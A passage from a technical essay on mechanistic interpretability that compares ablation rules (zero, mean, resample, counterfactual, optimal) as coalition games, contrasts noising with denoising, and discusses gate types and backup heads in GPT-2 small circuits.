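| Zero or mean | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Resample, independent sources | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Resample, shared source | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Counterfactual | 1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Counterfactual ablation normally uses a shared source because each prompt has one matched partner. Its leave-one-out value is 2 here because the replacement always has the wrong sign, while a random draw has the wrong sign only half the time.

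For a source prompt r, let v_r(S) be the metric when every absent component takes its output from the run on r. The shared-source resample game is the average of the games v_r over all source prompts, so under any linear value concept a component's score is the average of its scores in those games. The same holds for independent sources if r stands for a list of prompts, one per component. Computing the scores separately for each source before averaging them also shows how much they vary with the source.

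Mean ablation is also a single-reference game, with the average activations as the reference, but it isn't the average of the games v_r. In the a² example, every v_r gives the ablated model a value of 1, while mean ablation gives it 0. Averaging scores over more source prompts therefore won't generally bring them closer to the mean-ablation scores. However, mean ablation gives the same game as resampling from independent sources when the metric is linear in each component's output separately, as a × b is, because the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages. It still differs from the shared-source game by the covariance of a and b when both are absent.

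These choices also affect faithfulness. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) normalises the faithfulness of a circuit C as

(v(C) − v(∅)) / (v(N) − v(∅)).

The value of the fully ablated model cancels out of marginal contributions but not out of this ratio. In the shared-source version of the a × b game, the denominator is 0, so faithfulness is undefined. Seth and colleagues' toolkit marks such cases as invalid instead of reporting a number.

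### Combinations of activations that never occur

Researchers who score input features face a similar choice. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish two ways of averaging over missing features. An interventional value function keeps the features in a set S fixed and fills in the rest from a reference distribution, even if the resulting combination is unrealistic. A conditional value function averages the model's output only over inputs that really have those values. The two agree only when the features are independent.

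In these terms, resample ablation with a shared source is interventional. A conditional rule would draw an absent component's output only from prompts on which the intact components behave as they do on the current prompt. In the a × b example, b = +1 occurs only together with a = +1, so the replacement would equal the original value. Every coalition would be worth 1 and every score would be 0, even though the network multiplies a by b.

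The same thing would happen in real networks. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine any one neuron's value almost completely. A conditional game would therefore assign almost no leave-one-out value to any component. To learn what a component does, a researcher has to break its statistical ties to the rest of the network, which means running the model on combinations of activations that the model never produces by itself.

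This complicates a common argument for resampling. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing*, a method for testing explanations of network behaviour, objects that zero and mean ablation take a model "off distribution in an unprincipled manner". *The Hydra Effect* likewise calls resampling probably the most principled rule, because the replacement activations really occur. But they may not occur together with the rest of the model's activations. When a comes from one prompt and b from another, each value is natural, but the pair may be impossible. Li and Janson conclude that nearly any intervention on an internal component takes the model off its normal distribution, so being off distribution isn't enough to decide between the rules.

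Causal scrubbing controls some of these combinations. As *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it, connections outside the proposed circuit take their values from random inputs. Each connection inside the circuit takes its value from another input that agrees with the original input on the variable the explanation assigns to that connection. This is a limited kind of conditioning, based on the hypothesis being tested rather than on all the other activations.

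Nothing in ordinary training makes zero a neutral value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) notes that a zero can be so unusual at some points in a network that it sends later components a strong signal of its own. Training with dropout, which randomly switches parts off, would teach a model to treat zero as absence, but Li and Janson note that this produces a different model, one that is probably more redundant and so harder to divide into circuits.

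### What the replacement leaves in place

Mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep whatever is constant across them. Zero ablation removes both. Miller and colleagues show the effect of this difference in a model whose algorithm is known, because it was built with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The program, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x.

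In this model, an edge runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the encoding of each token's position from it. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling the edge replaces this information with an identical copy. The output doesn't change, whatever else is absent, so the edge is a null player. Zero ablation destroys the positional information, which the model needs, so under that rule the edge is not a null player. Whether something is a null player thus depends on the removal rule as well as on the network.

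The difference had already affected a published comparison. Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery algorithms on Tracr models, and none recovered the full "ground truth" circuit. Miller and colleagues found that the algorithms removed edges by resampling, or by an approximation to it, while the ground truth listed the edges needed under zero ablation. When they used resampling for both the algorithms and the ground truth, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

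Miller and colleagues also re-examined the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had found to keep 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Replacing the mean over three-name prompts with activations from individual three-name prompts systematically lowered this figure, though the drop was statistically significant only for ablating whole heads, not edges. Ablating edges instead of heads raised the figure substantially, but it also changes the players in the game. Depending on the method, faithfulness could exceed 100 per cent or fall below 0. Miller and colleagues suggest that such scores would have made the original researchers less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different edges.

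Faithfulness also depended on the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues used about seven per sentence template, and Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness rose steadily as they added more. This fits the drop under resampling, because the mean over one prompt is that prompt's activation, so mean ablation resembles resampling more closely the fewer prompts it averages.

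The percentage of the logit difference that a circuit recovers also varies widely between prompts. Under mean ablation, the interquartile range was up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while overshooting on some prompts and undershooting on others.

A mean can also leave in too much information. In their IOI experiments, Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each token position but pooled the later positions, because the prompts differ in length. Without pooling, the mean at the final position of the longest prompt would come from that prompt alone and would identify it.

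### Deletion, spoofing and the best constant

Li and Janson propose choosing between the rules by asking what the model's best possible performance on the task would have been without the component. An ablation can hurt performance in two ways. Deletion removes the information about the prompt that the component normally supplies. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the prompt as a different one, or puts it in an incoherent state because the replacement conflicts with information from other components. Li and Janson want to measure only the effect of deletion.

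One of their examples has two possible inputs with different correct labels, and a classifier that tells them apart using a single component. Without the component's information, a sensible classifier would give each label a probability of one half, for a Kullback–Leibler loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If we instead insert the component's activation from the other input, the classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, even though the component carried the same information in both cases.

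Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by replacing a component's output with the constant that gives the lowest average loss over prompts. No other total ablation can give a lower average loss. To see why, let g(a) be the average loss when the constant a replaces the output, and let a* be the constant that minimises g. Any other total ablation replaces the output with some quantity A, possibly random, that is independent of the prompt. Because of this independence, the prompts have the same distribution whatever value A takes, so the average loss when A = a is g(a). The overall loss is the average of g(A), which can't be lower than the minimum, g(a*). The proof doesn't cover counterfactual ablation, where the replacement depends on the prompt.

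The mean is the best constant, a*, under two restrictive conditions: the loss is the squared distance between outputs, and the rest of the network is linear in the component with coefficients independent of it. Optimal ablation extends the idea of choosing the best constant to networks that aren't linear.

Li and Janson removed each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on the IOI task. They measured the loss gap as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions.

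| Removal rule | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Since the optimal constant contains no information about the prompt, Li and Janson attribute to spoofing all of the effect that the other total rules measure beyond that of optimal ablation. For the median component, spoofing would account for two thirds of the effect measured by mean ablation and almost nine tenths of that measured by zero ablation. These are all leave-one-out values, so the coalition stays the same and only the meaning of absence changes.

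The ablation methods differ less in how they rank components than in the size of the effects they measure. Mean, resample and counterfactual-mean ablation all have a rank correlation of about 0.83 with counterfactual ablation, and zero ablation is the outlier. Li and Janson treat counterfactual ablation as the best of the earlier measures of deletion, so they count its 0.907 correlation with optimal ablation as evidence for optimal ablation. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because counterfactual ablation can itself spoof. The median ratio between optimal and counterfactual ablation is close to 1, but the average gap is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation, so a minority of components must account for most of the difference.

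Resampling works better when the prompts are similar. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a year such as "18__" with a later one than the prompt mentioned. All prompts follow one template, and replacing activations with those from a random prompt does relatively little harm. IOI prompts have several sentence structures, so a random prompt may have a different word at almost every position, and the loss is much higher. Counterfactual ablation avoids this by matching prompts word for word, but this isn't possible for some tasks. For example, adding "not" to a sentence shifts every later token by one place.

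### Constants that change with the coalition

Optimal ablation has a complication that the other rules lack, which is that the best constant for one component can depend on which others are absent. The a × b example shows this with a little arithmetic. Let the loss be the squared distance between the output and the intact model's output of 1. If only a is absent and the constant c replaces it, the output is c or −c, and the average loss is

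½(1 − c)² + ½(1 + c)² = 1 + c².

If only a is absent, its best constant is 0, with a loss of 1. If both components are absent, setting both to 1 reproduces the intact output, with a loss of 0. The best constant for a therefore changes from 0 to 1 when b is also absent.

Let v be the negative of the loss. If we refit the constants for every coalition, v is 0 for the intact model, −1 with one component intact and 0 with none, so each Shapley value is 0. If we instead keep the constants fitted to single removals, both constants are 0, v for the fully ablated model becomes −1, and each Shapley value is ½. The leave-one-out values are 1 in both cases.

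Li and Janson report this dependence in real circuits, where the best constants differ from one candidate circuit to another. Refitting the constants for every candidate would take too much computation, so they could not use optimal ablation with search methods like ACDC that test edges one by one. Instead, they used a method that learns the circuit and the constants together. They also fitted one constant per component, so all edges leaving an absent component carry the same value. Separate constants for each edge would have added many parameters and might have increased the model's computational capacity.

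"Optimal ablation" therefore refers to at least two games. If a researcher refits the constants for each coalition, the marginal contribution of i to S includes the effect of retuning the constants for the other absent components. This is still a valid game and every axiom applies, but a component's replacement now depends on which others are absent. If the constants stay frozen, each component has a single replacement, which may not be the best one when other components are also absent.

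The proof of optimality also applies to sets of components if we fit their constants jointly. For each coalition, the refitted game then has the lowest loss of any total ablation. Leave-one-out values are therefore smallest under optimal ablation, since the intact model has zero loss under every rule. The sum of the Shapley values is also smallest, because by efficiency it equals the loss of the fully ablated model, but the individual Shapley values need not be smaller.

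Optimal ablation helped most in the search for circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the best circuits under optimal ablation had 32 per cent less loss than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent less than under mean ablation and 88 per cent less than under resample ablation. The choice of ablation also affected how well the hand-built circuit of Wang and colleagues compared with others. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 per cent less loss than theirs, whereas under the other rules automated search found smaller circuits with 84 to 85 per cent less loss.

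Li and Janson take this as support for their rule, since careful manual analysis should have found most of the important parts. Alternatively, fitting constants to each circuit may partly compensate for whatever the circuit leaves out, which would narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one. Li and Janson acknowledge that the constants may also bring out mechanisms the model doesn't normally use for the task, but they think this is unlikely when the task is complex.

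### Comparisons since 2025

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared three removal rules in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, by using each to find circuits with edge attribution patching. Their main score is the area between a circuit's faithfulness, measured at many circuit sizes, and perfect faithfulness, so lower is better. They also tested a model they had trained to implement a known IOI circuit, where the score measures how well the method ranks true edges above false ones, and higher is better.

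| Test | Counterfactual | Mean | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Known circuit (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation won the first three tests, on GPT-2 by a wide margin. But Mueller and colleagues say they expected this, because they also evaluated every circuit with counterfactual ablation. A circuit chosen for one game should do well when scored in that game. Counterfactual ablation came last, though not by much, on the known circuit, where the list of correct edges doesn't depend on the ablation used for evaluation. The benchmark also didn't test optimal ablation as Li and Janson recommend it, but a variant that takes less compute. Mueller and colleagues fitted the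 constants to the task in advance and did not relearn them along with the circuit.

Several later studies repeated an experiment under more than one ablation rule. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads returned it to ordinary addition on all prompts, whether the researchers used zeros, means or activations from matched prompts. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found much less agreement between rules. Some of its circuits for completing Python documentation worked with activations from corrupted prompts but fell to an accuracy of 0.00 under mean ablation, while a similar circuit in another model kept 0.92. The results suggest that sensitivity to the rule grows as more edges are ablated.

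The definition of v makes this pattern plausible, because the removal rule has no effect on the value of the intact model but affects every component in the fully ablated one. The choice of rule should therefore matter less when a few components are removed from a working model than when a small circuit is tested by itself, where almost every component is replaced. This isn't guaranteed, since Li and Janson found large relative differences with only one component absent.

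The ablation rule can also change a study's conclusion. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits extracted from one band of inputs work better on that band than on others. Under resample ablation, they had a small advantage that was statistically significant in every model. The advantage was not significant in any model under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The study concluded that the advantage came from the resampled activations rather than from real specialisation.

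Seth and colleagues warn that the ablation rule can reverse rankings of discovery methods, and their own results include an example. They scored IOI circuits from six algorithms in GPT-2 small. EAP-GP, a gradient-based method, scored a perfect 1.000 when corrupted activations replaced everything outside its circuit, but 0.217 when zeros did. CD-T, which uses no gradients, scored 0.894 with corrupted activations and 1.000 with zeros.

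In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the choice of coalition mattered more than the choice of replacement for finding the backup heads of the IOI circuit. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.603 with zeros, 0.691 with resampling, 0.699 with random noise and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means a perfect ranking. Measuring heads while others were also ablated scored between 0.941 and 0.974 with the same four replacements.

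*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested whether circuits reproduce a model's mistakes as well as its correct answers, and fitted the constants jointly for each circuit. This improved agreement with the model for some of the Python documentation circuits, but large gaps remained on IOI. Means and resampled activations chosen with the model's errors in mind increased agreement on the exact errors in IOI, so the prompts that supply the replacements can matter as well as the formula for computing them.

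The choice of counterfactual prompts had a milder effect in *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), which compared four ways of corrupting the input to a protein model. The corruption method changed the size of the resulting circuits more than the mechanism they revealed.

### Whether each question has one correct rule

Miller and colleagues argue that the removal rule partly defines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if the researcher takes that for granted and wants to know how the model chooses between names. Mueller and colleagues similarly argue that counterfactual prompts largely define the task.

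Miller and colleagues think there is often no clearly correct method for other choices, such as the one between means and resampling. When they posted the paper online, a reader replied that a sufficiently clear question does have a correct kind of ablation, and gave the example of zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch. Another possibility raised in the discussion was that mean ablation is only an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. Li and Janson go further than the reader by stating a single question about importance and proving that one rule answers it.

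An ablation rule can also be defended on practical grounds even if it isn't ideal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses mean ablation, partly because the resulting circuits leave out fewer relevant parts than those found with activation patching. It accepts that mean ablation is a weaker test than causal scrubbing, and reports that even part of causal scrubbing was much harder for its circuits to pass.

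A clear question rules out some ways of removing components. Someone who asks which components carry information that varies between prompts shouldn't use zero ablation on the Tracr model, because it would count an edge that carries only positions. But that question doesn't determine whether two absent components in the a × b game should take their values from the same source prompt, and the Shapley value is 0 or ½ depending on the answer. Li and Janson's question likewise doesn't specify whether to refit the constants for each coalition, or whether to allow a different constant at each token position. They used one constant per position when they removed single components and one for all positions when they searched for circuits. A question that settled all of these choices would have to state what replaces every absent component in every coalition, so it would already contain a complete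 removal rule.

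## Noising and denoising: one component tested at the two extremes

A researcher with a matched pair of prompts can put one corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) or one clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising). Noising tests a component against the full coalition. Denoising is often not the matching test against the empty coalition, because the two experiments usually belong to different games.

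### Two coalitions out of many

Under the counterfactual rule, v(S) is the metric on the clean prompt when the components in S run normally and every other component outputs what it did on the corrupted prompt. The clean run gives v(N), and noising component i gives v(N without i). The drop in the metric is therefore component i's leave-one-out value, which puts all the weight on the coalition of all other components. The same holds when a single component's output is replaced with zeros, a mean or a resampled activation, because all other components still run normally.

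A denoised run has one clean component in an otherwise corrupted model. If we treat this run as v({i}) and the plain corrupted run as v(∅), denoising gives the add-one-in value, which puts all the weight on the empty coalition. Treating the runs this way is correct if no component feeds another and everything that differs between the prompts reaches the output through the components. The pairs below meet both conditions, and v(∅) is 0 for each.

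| Pair | v(A) | v(B) | v(A, B) | Noising, each | Denoising, each | Shapley, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Additive | ½ | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The noising score minus the denoising score is the Harsanyi dividend of the pair, which is +1 for AND, −1 for OR and 0 for the additive pair. The Shapley value is the same in all three rows, so it doesn't distinguish these cases, although the two simpler experiments together do.

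Heimersheim and Nanda say that noising tests which activations are necessary to maintain a behaviour, and denoising tests which are sufficient to restore it. They point out that neither property implies the other. Each component of the AND pair is necessary but not sufficient, while each component of the OR pair is sufficient but not necessary. Neither term fits the additive pair well, since removing one component removes half the behaviour and restoring one restores half.

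Whether a component is necessary or sufficient also depends on the state of the other components. In the OR pair, A is unnecessary only while B is intact, so the model may use A even if A's noising score is zero. Similarly, a "sufficient" component may not be able to perform the task alone, because the corrupted run still supplies everything the two prompts have in common, such as the grammar of the sentence, and the later layers that turn the component's output into a word. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for interpreting models that score answers, labels the two modes "necessity" and "sufficiency" and recommends denoising to find "which components alone flip the call", though those components also depend on what the corrupted run supplies.

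The noising score is the leave-one-out value of its game, and the denoising score is the add-one-in value of its game, so both satisfy linearity, null player and symmetry. Neither satisfies efficiency, which would require the scores to sum to 1 in both the AND pair and the OR pair. In the AND pair, the noising scores sum to 2 and the denoising scores sum to 0. In the OR pair, these totals are reversed.

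*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) gives a continuous example. Its toy network takes two inputs, a and b, and outputs a + b − ab, which is an OR when the inputs are 0 or 1. Setting a to zero lowers the output by a − ab, and restoring a while b is zero raises it by a. The two removal scores total a + b − 2ab and the two restoration scores total a + b, so the network's output is halfway between the totals. The Shapley values, a − ab/2 and b − ab/2, add up to that output.

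The failure can be large in a trained model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched groups of heads in GPT-2 small with activations from three-name prompts. Removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and removing the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44, but removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. If we treat the two groups as two players, their leave-one-out values total 6.19, which is more than the 3.68 to be divided between them. Their add-one-in values are 2.24 for the circuit and −1.08 for the other heads, a total of 1.16. The other heads raise the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is removed.

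### Fixed and recomputed activations

Both experiments fix the patched component's activation, and the model recomputes the rest. Noising removes the component while the others are intact, whereas denoising restores it while the others are corrupted.

A denoised run doesn't generally measure v({i}). To measure v({i}), we would run the clean prompt, fix every component except i at its corrupted value, and let i recompute. Component i would then receive mostly corrupted input, and no later component could respond to its output. In a denoised run, i has the activation it computed from entirely clean input, and later components do respond to its output.

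The simplest case is a serial chain in which B copies A and the model outputs B's value. A outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Let u(S) be the metric when the components in S have their clean activations and the rest recompute on the corrupted prompt. Denoising a component gives its add-one-in value in this second game.

| Clean components | Noising game v | Denoising game u |
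|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A, B | 1 | 1 |

In the noising game, the add-one-in values of A and B are both 0. A alone has no effect because B stays at its corrupted value of 0, and B alone has no effect because it copies the corrupted A. Actual denoising gives both components a value of 1, because B copies a restored A, and a restored B already contains what it received from A on the clean run, so the same network is an AND in the noising game and an OR in the denoising game.

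Noising also gives both components a score of 1 here. Someone who expected two serial components to behave like an AND gate would look for high noising scores and low denoising scores, and so would not recognise the chain.

Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because its saved activation already reflects clean versions of everything before it. Restoring the head alone does not recover "Prize", because the neuron also depends on "Peace".

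If no player affects another and the players carry every difference between the prompts, v and u are equal on every coalition. Attention heads in a transformer break both conditions. Later heads take the outputs of earlier ones as input, and when only heads are players, the word embeddings and MLPs also carry differences between the prompts. Even the baselines then differ, since v(∅) is computed with the clean words still as input, while u(∅) comes from the ordinary corrupted run.

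A third game contains both scores for a given component. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare a component with its bypass, which is everything else in the residual stream at the point where the component writes its output. Treat the component and its bypass as two players, and let all later layers recompute. Noising is then the component's leave-one-out value and denoising its add-one-in value, and the two differ by the interaction

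Y(both clean) − Y(only the component clean) − Y(only the bypass clean) + Y(both corrupted),

where Y is the metric. This is the Harsanyi dividend of the two players. The component's Shapley value in this game is the average of its noising and denoising scores. Each component has its own bypass, though, so these averages come from a different game for each head and needn't add up to anything.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is at most the product of how far the component's activation moves between the prompts, how far the bypass moves, and how sharply the later computation curves. So noising and denoising should agree when the prompts are similar. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings of heads correlate at 0.996 on a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For IOI, the correlation is 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swaps the two names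 and 0.509 when it uses three unrelated names. With three unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, it is 0.15.

Noising and denoising rank some of the best-known heads in the circuit differently. Name Mover head 9.9 scores 2.575 under denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but 0.294 under noising, which puts it twelfth. The nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads show the opposite pattern, with all nine in the top 26 under noising but only one under denoising. These heads detect and process a repeated name, and the three-name prompt has none, so restoring one of them still leaves the others with no repeated name to process.

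Compiled models are a poor place to look for such disagreements. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component they patched. Each operation in these models reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. A discovery method that works equally well with noising and denoising on Tracr models may still depend heavily on which one is used on a trained model.

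### Sorting edges into three gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the differences between noising and denoising to classify the edges of a circuit. They divide the edges entering each component into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where an ADDER's inputs contribute independently. They argue that noising and denoising both recover every edge of the ADDER gates, but only noising recovers every edge of the AND gates and only denoising recovers every edge of the OR gates. Greedy pruning does slightly better because it leaves earlier deletions in place. Under noising, it finds one edge of each OR gate, and the search order determines which.

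Chen and colleagues' second result describes the smallest circuit that meets each of two standards, faithfulness and completeness. A faithful circuit C must have a high v(C), which requires all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate. For completeness, deleting the circuit from the model must destroy the behaviour, so v(N without C) must be low. This requires all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate. A search that rewards only faithfulness and small size therefore tends to drop the duplicate edges in OR gates.

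To recover all three types, they run both noising and denoising and select edges by the combined effect. They also compare the noising and denoising circuits, labelling an edge AND if only the noising circuit contains it, OR if only the denoising circuit does, and ADDER if both do. They first checked their claims on a one-layer toy transformer with two heads. The AND version computes ReLU(x − 1), where x is the sum of the two heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each active head outputs 1, so the result is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. The OR version computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x). On the OR gate, noising with ACDC or with EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges, found one of the two heads. A gradient estimate, which scores each edge with all the others in place, found neither.

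They then tested the combined procedure on three tasks in GPT-2 small, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. Deleting a combined circuit damaged the model more than deleting a noising circuit of the same size. Combined circuits also varied less across 30 random seeds. For IOI circuits of 5,000 edges, two noising circuits differed on average by about 510 more edges than two combined circuits with EdgePruning, 127 more with ACDC, and 14.5 more with the gradient method. These results support the claim that noising chooses somewhat arbitrarily among duplicates.

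Faithfulness improved much less. Combined circuits were about as faithful as noising circuits overall, though they did better with the gradient method. Denoising circuits were less faithful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to show that their circuits are superior, and they describe the contribution as largely theoretical.

They checked the labels by removing one or two edges that enter the same component. Removing the second edge did little further damage for AND edges but a lot for ADDER edges. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but this is weak evidence because edges get that label only if the noising search did not select them. The AND result is more informative because the labelling didn't use these paired removals. In the IOI circuit, the inputs to an AND gate mostly came from heads with different functions and the inputs to an OR gate from heads with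 the same function, as one would expect if AND inputs work together and OR inputs duplicate each other.

The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is too small, it leaves out ADDER edges, which then get the label AND. If it's too large, some ADDER edges get the label OR. Chen and colleagues varied the denoising circuit from 60 to 140 edges while keeping the noising circuit at 100, and settled on roughly equal sizes. But if the sizes are exactly equal, the numbers of AND and OR edges must also be equal in any model, because each circuit consists of the shared ADDER edges plus one other type. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found nearly equal numbers of the three types with ACDC.

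Three gates are also too few to describe how components interact. The proofs assume that the gate's receiving component connects directly to the output. Suppose instead that A and B form one AND gate, C and D form another, and either gate is enough to produce the behaviour. Noising any one of the four has no effect because the other gate still works, and denoising any one has no effect because the other input to its gate is still corrupted. Each component still has a Shapley value of ¼.

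Greedy search does find components here, but their labels are arbitrary. If it visits A, B, C and D in that order, noising keeps C and D, while denoising keeps B and D. This labels B as OR, C as AND and D as ADDER, and leaves A unlabelled, even though all four have the same role.

Harmful components also make it harder to infer the type of gate from the sign of an interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found clear AND-like dependence in all 36 pairs that combine an S-Inhibition head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token head, since each head mattered less once the other was removed. The two heads that push against the correct name also depend on the S-Inhibition heads. Removing head 8.6 changes the noising score of one of them, head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62. Because head 10.7's effect is negative, the interaction has the sign of an OR gate, even though the heads aren't duplicates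 and the harm done by 10.7 depends on 8.6.

### Backup heads and self-repair

The main argument for denoising is usually that heads can have backups. If a second head can perform the first head's function, noising either one has little effect, as in an OR gate. This applies to two heads that perform the same function in parallel, but a head that becomes active only when another fails behaves differently.

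Wang and colleagues found the IOI backups by removing all three Name Movers, searching again for heads that directly affected the output, and selecting the eight strongest. Before the removal, only four of the eight closely resembled Name Movers. Two others copied both names equally, and the last two mainly followed the subject. They guessed that dropout during training caused the redundancy.

The finding also led them to propose a stricter test of circuit completeness than the one Chen and colleagues use. For every subset K of the circuit C, v(C without K) should be close to v(N without K), so that removing K affects the circuit and the model similarly. Their circuit passed when K was chosen at random or consisted of a whole class of heads. When they searched for the K with the largest gap between the two values, they found a gap of 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original logit difference.

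*The Hydra Effect* showed that later layers can compensate for an ablated layer even in a model trained without dropout. It studied factual recall in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, ablating one layer at a time on 1,209 prompts and measuring how much each later layer's direct contribution to the predicted word changed. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70 per cent of the loss from ablating an attention layer.

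That figure combines two mechanisms. Some later attention layers contributed more after the ablation, as backups would. Some later MLPs normally lower the predicted word's score, which the study calls erasure, and they lowered it less once the attention layer no longer raised it. At layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from these MLPs.

Two small models show how the mechanisms differ. In the first, the main head outputs 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup outputs 0.7 if the prompt is clean and the main head's output is missing, and 0 otherwise. The metric is the sum of the two outputs, so v is 1 with both heads or only the main head intact, 0.7 with only the backup, and 0 with neither. The second model replaces the backup with an eraser, which outputs −0.7 times the main head's output.

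| Score | Main head, with backup | Backup | Main head, with eraser | Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising (leave-one-out) | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Add-one-in, noising game | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley, noising game | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | −0.35 |
| Actual denoising | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |

The main head's first three scores are the same in both models. But denoising distinguishes the models, because the eraser responds to the restored head and cancels most of its effect, while the backup stays off.

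The backup scores 0 in both directions. Denoising copies its activation from the clean run, where the main head was working and the backup output nothing. The add-one-in value is 0.7 because, in that experiment, the backup recomputes on the clean prompt with the main head absent. In the denoising game the backup is a null player, so it scores 0 however that game's coalitions are weighted. Chen and colleagues' claim that denoising recovers every OR edge therefore holds for duplicates active on the clean run, but not for dormant backups.

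Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements suggest that the IOI circuit contains both backups that are already active and backups that are dormant until the Name Movers are removed. The four backups that resemble Name Movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Removing the Name Movers barely changes the noising scores of three of them, heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, so these three don't seem to be dormant. Head 10.2 behaves more like a dormant backup. Its denoising score is only about 0.12, but its noising score rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the Name Movers are removed. Head 11.2's noising score even changes sign, from −0.36 to +0.24.

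Finding a dormant backup requires removing what it backs up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does this systematically. The researcher supplies a primary set P, here the three Name Movers, and ablates each of the other 141 heads twice, once with P intact and once with P removed. Each head's score is how much the size of its effect on the model's output logits, weighted by the model's original probabilities, grows when P is removed. In coalition terms, the method compares a head's marginal contribution when all 143 other heads are intact with its contribution when only the 140 outside P are intact.

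The study proves that a perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant head can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact model. It also proves that removing P changes a head's effect on the logits by the sum of all the interactions that link the head to members of P. The method measures this sum in two passes over the heads, without estimating each interaction separately.

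The method scored 0.941 on the eight documented backups, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.665 for the strongest attribution baseline that used only the intact model. Looking for heads that are active together scored 0.93 without removing P, but knocking out the heads chosen this way matched the effect of knocking out the documented backups less closely. Measuring the size of each head's effect only after removing P scored 0.758, so comparing the model with and without P matters as well as removing it. The researchers also tried 16 other sets of three heads, chosen from 5,000 random sets to match the Name Movers in depth and in the damage caused by removing them. The average score with these sets was 0.40, which suggests that the backups respond to the loss of the Name Movers in particular and not to damage in general.

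A further experiment tested whether recomputation produces the repair. Removing the Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29. When the researchers also fixed the documented backups at their activations from the intact model, it fell by another 0.57. Fixing the eight heads that the method ranked highest lowered the logit difference by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

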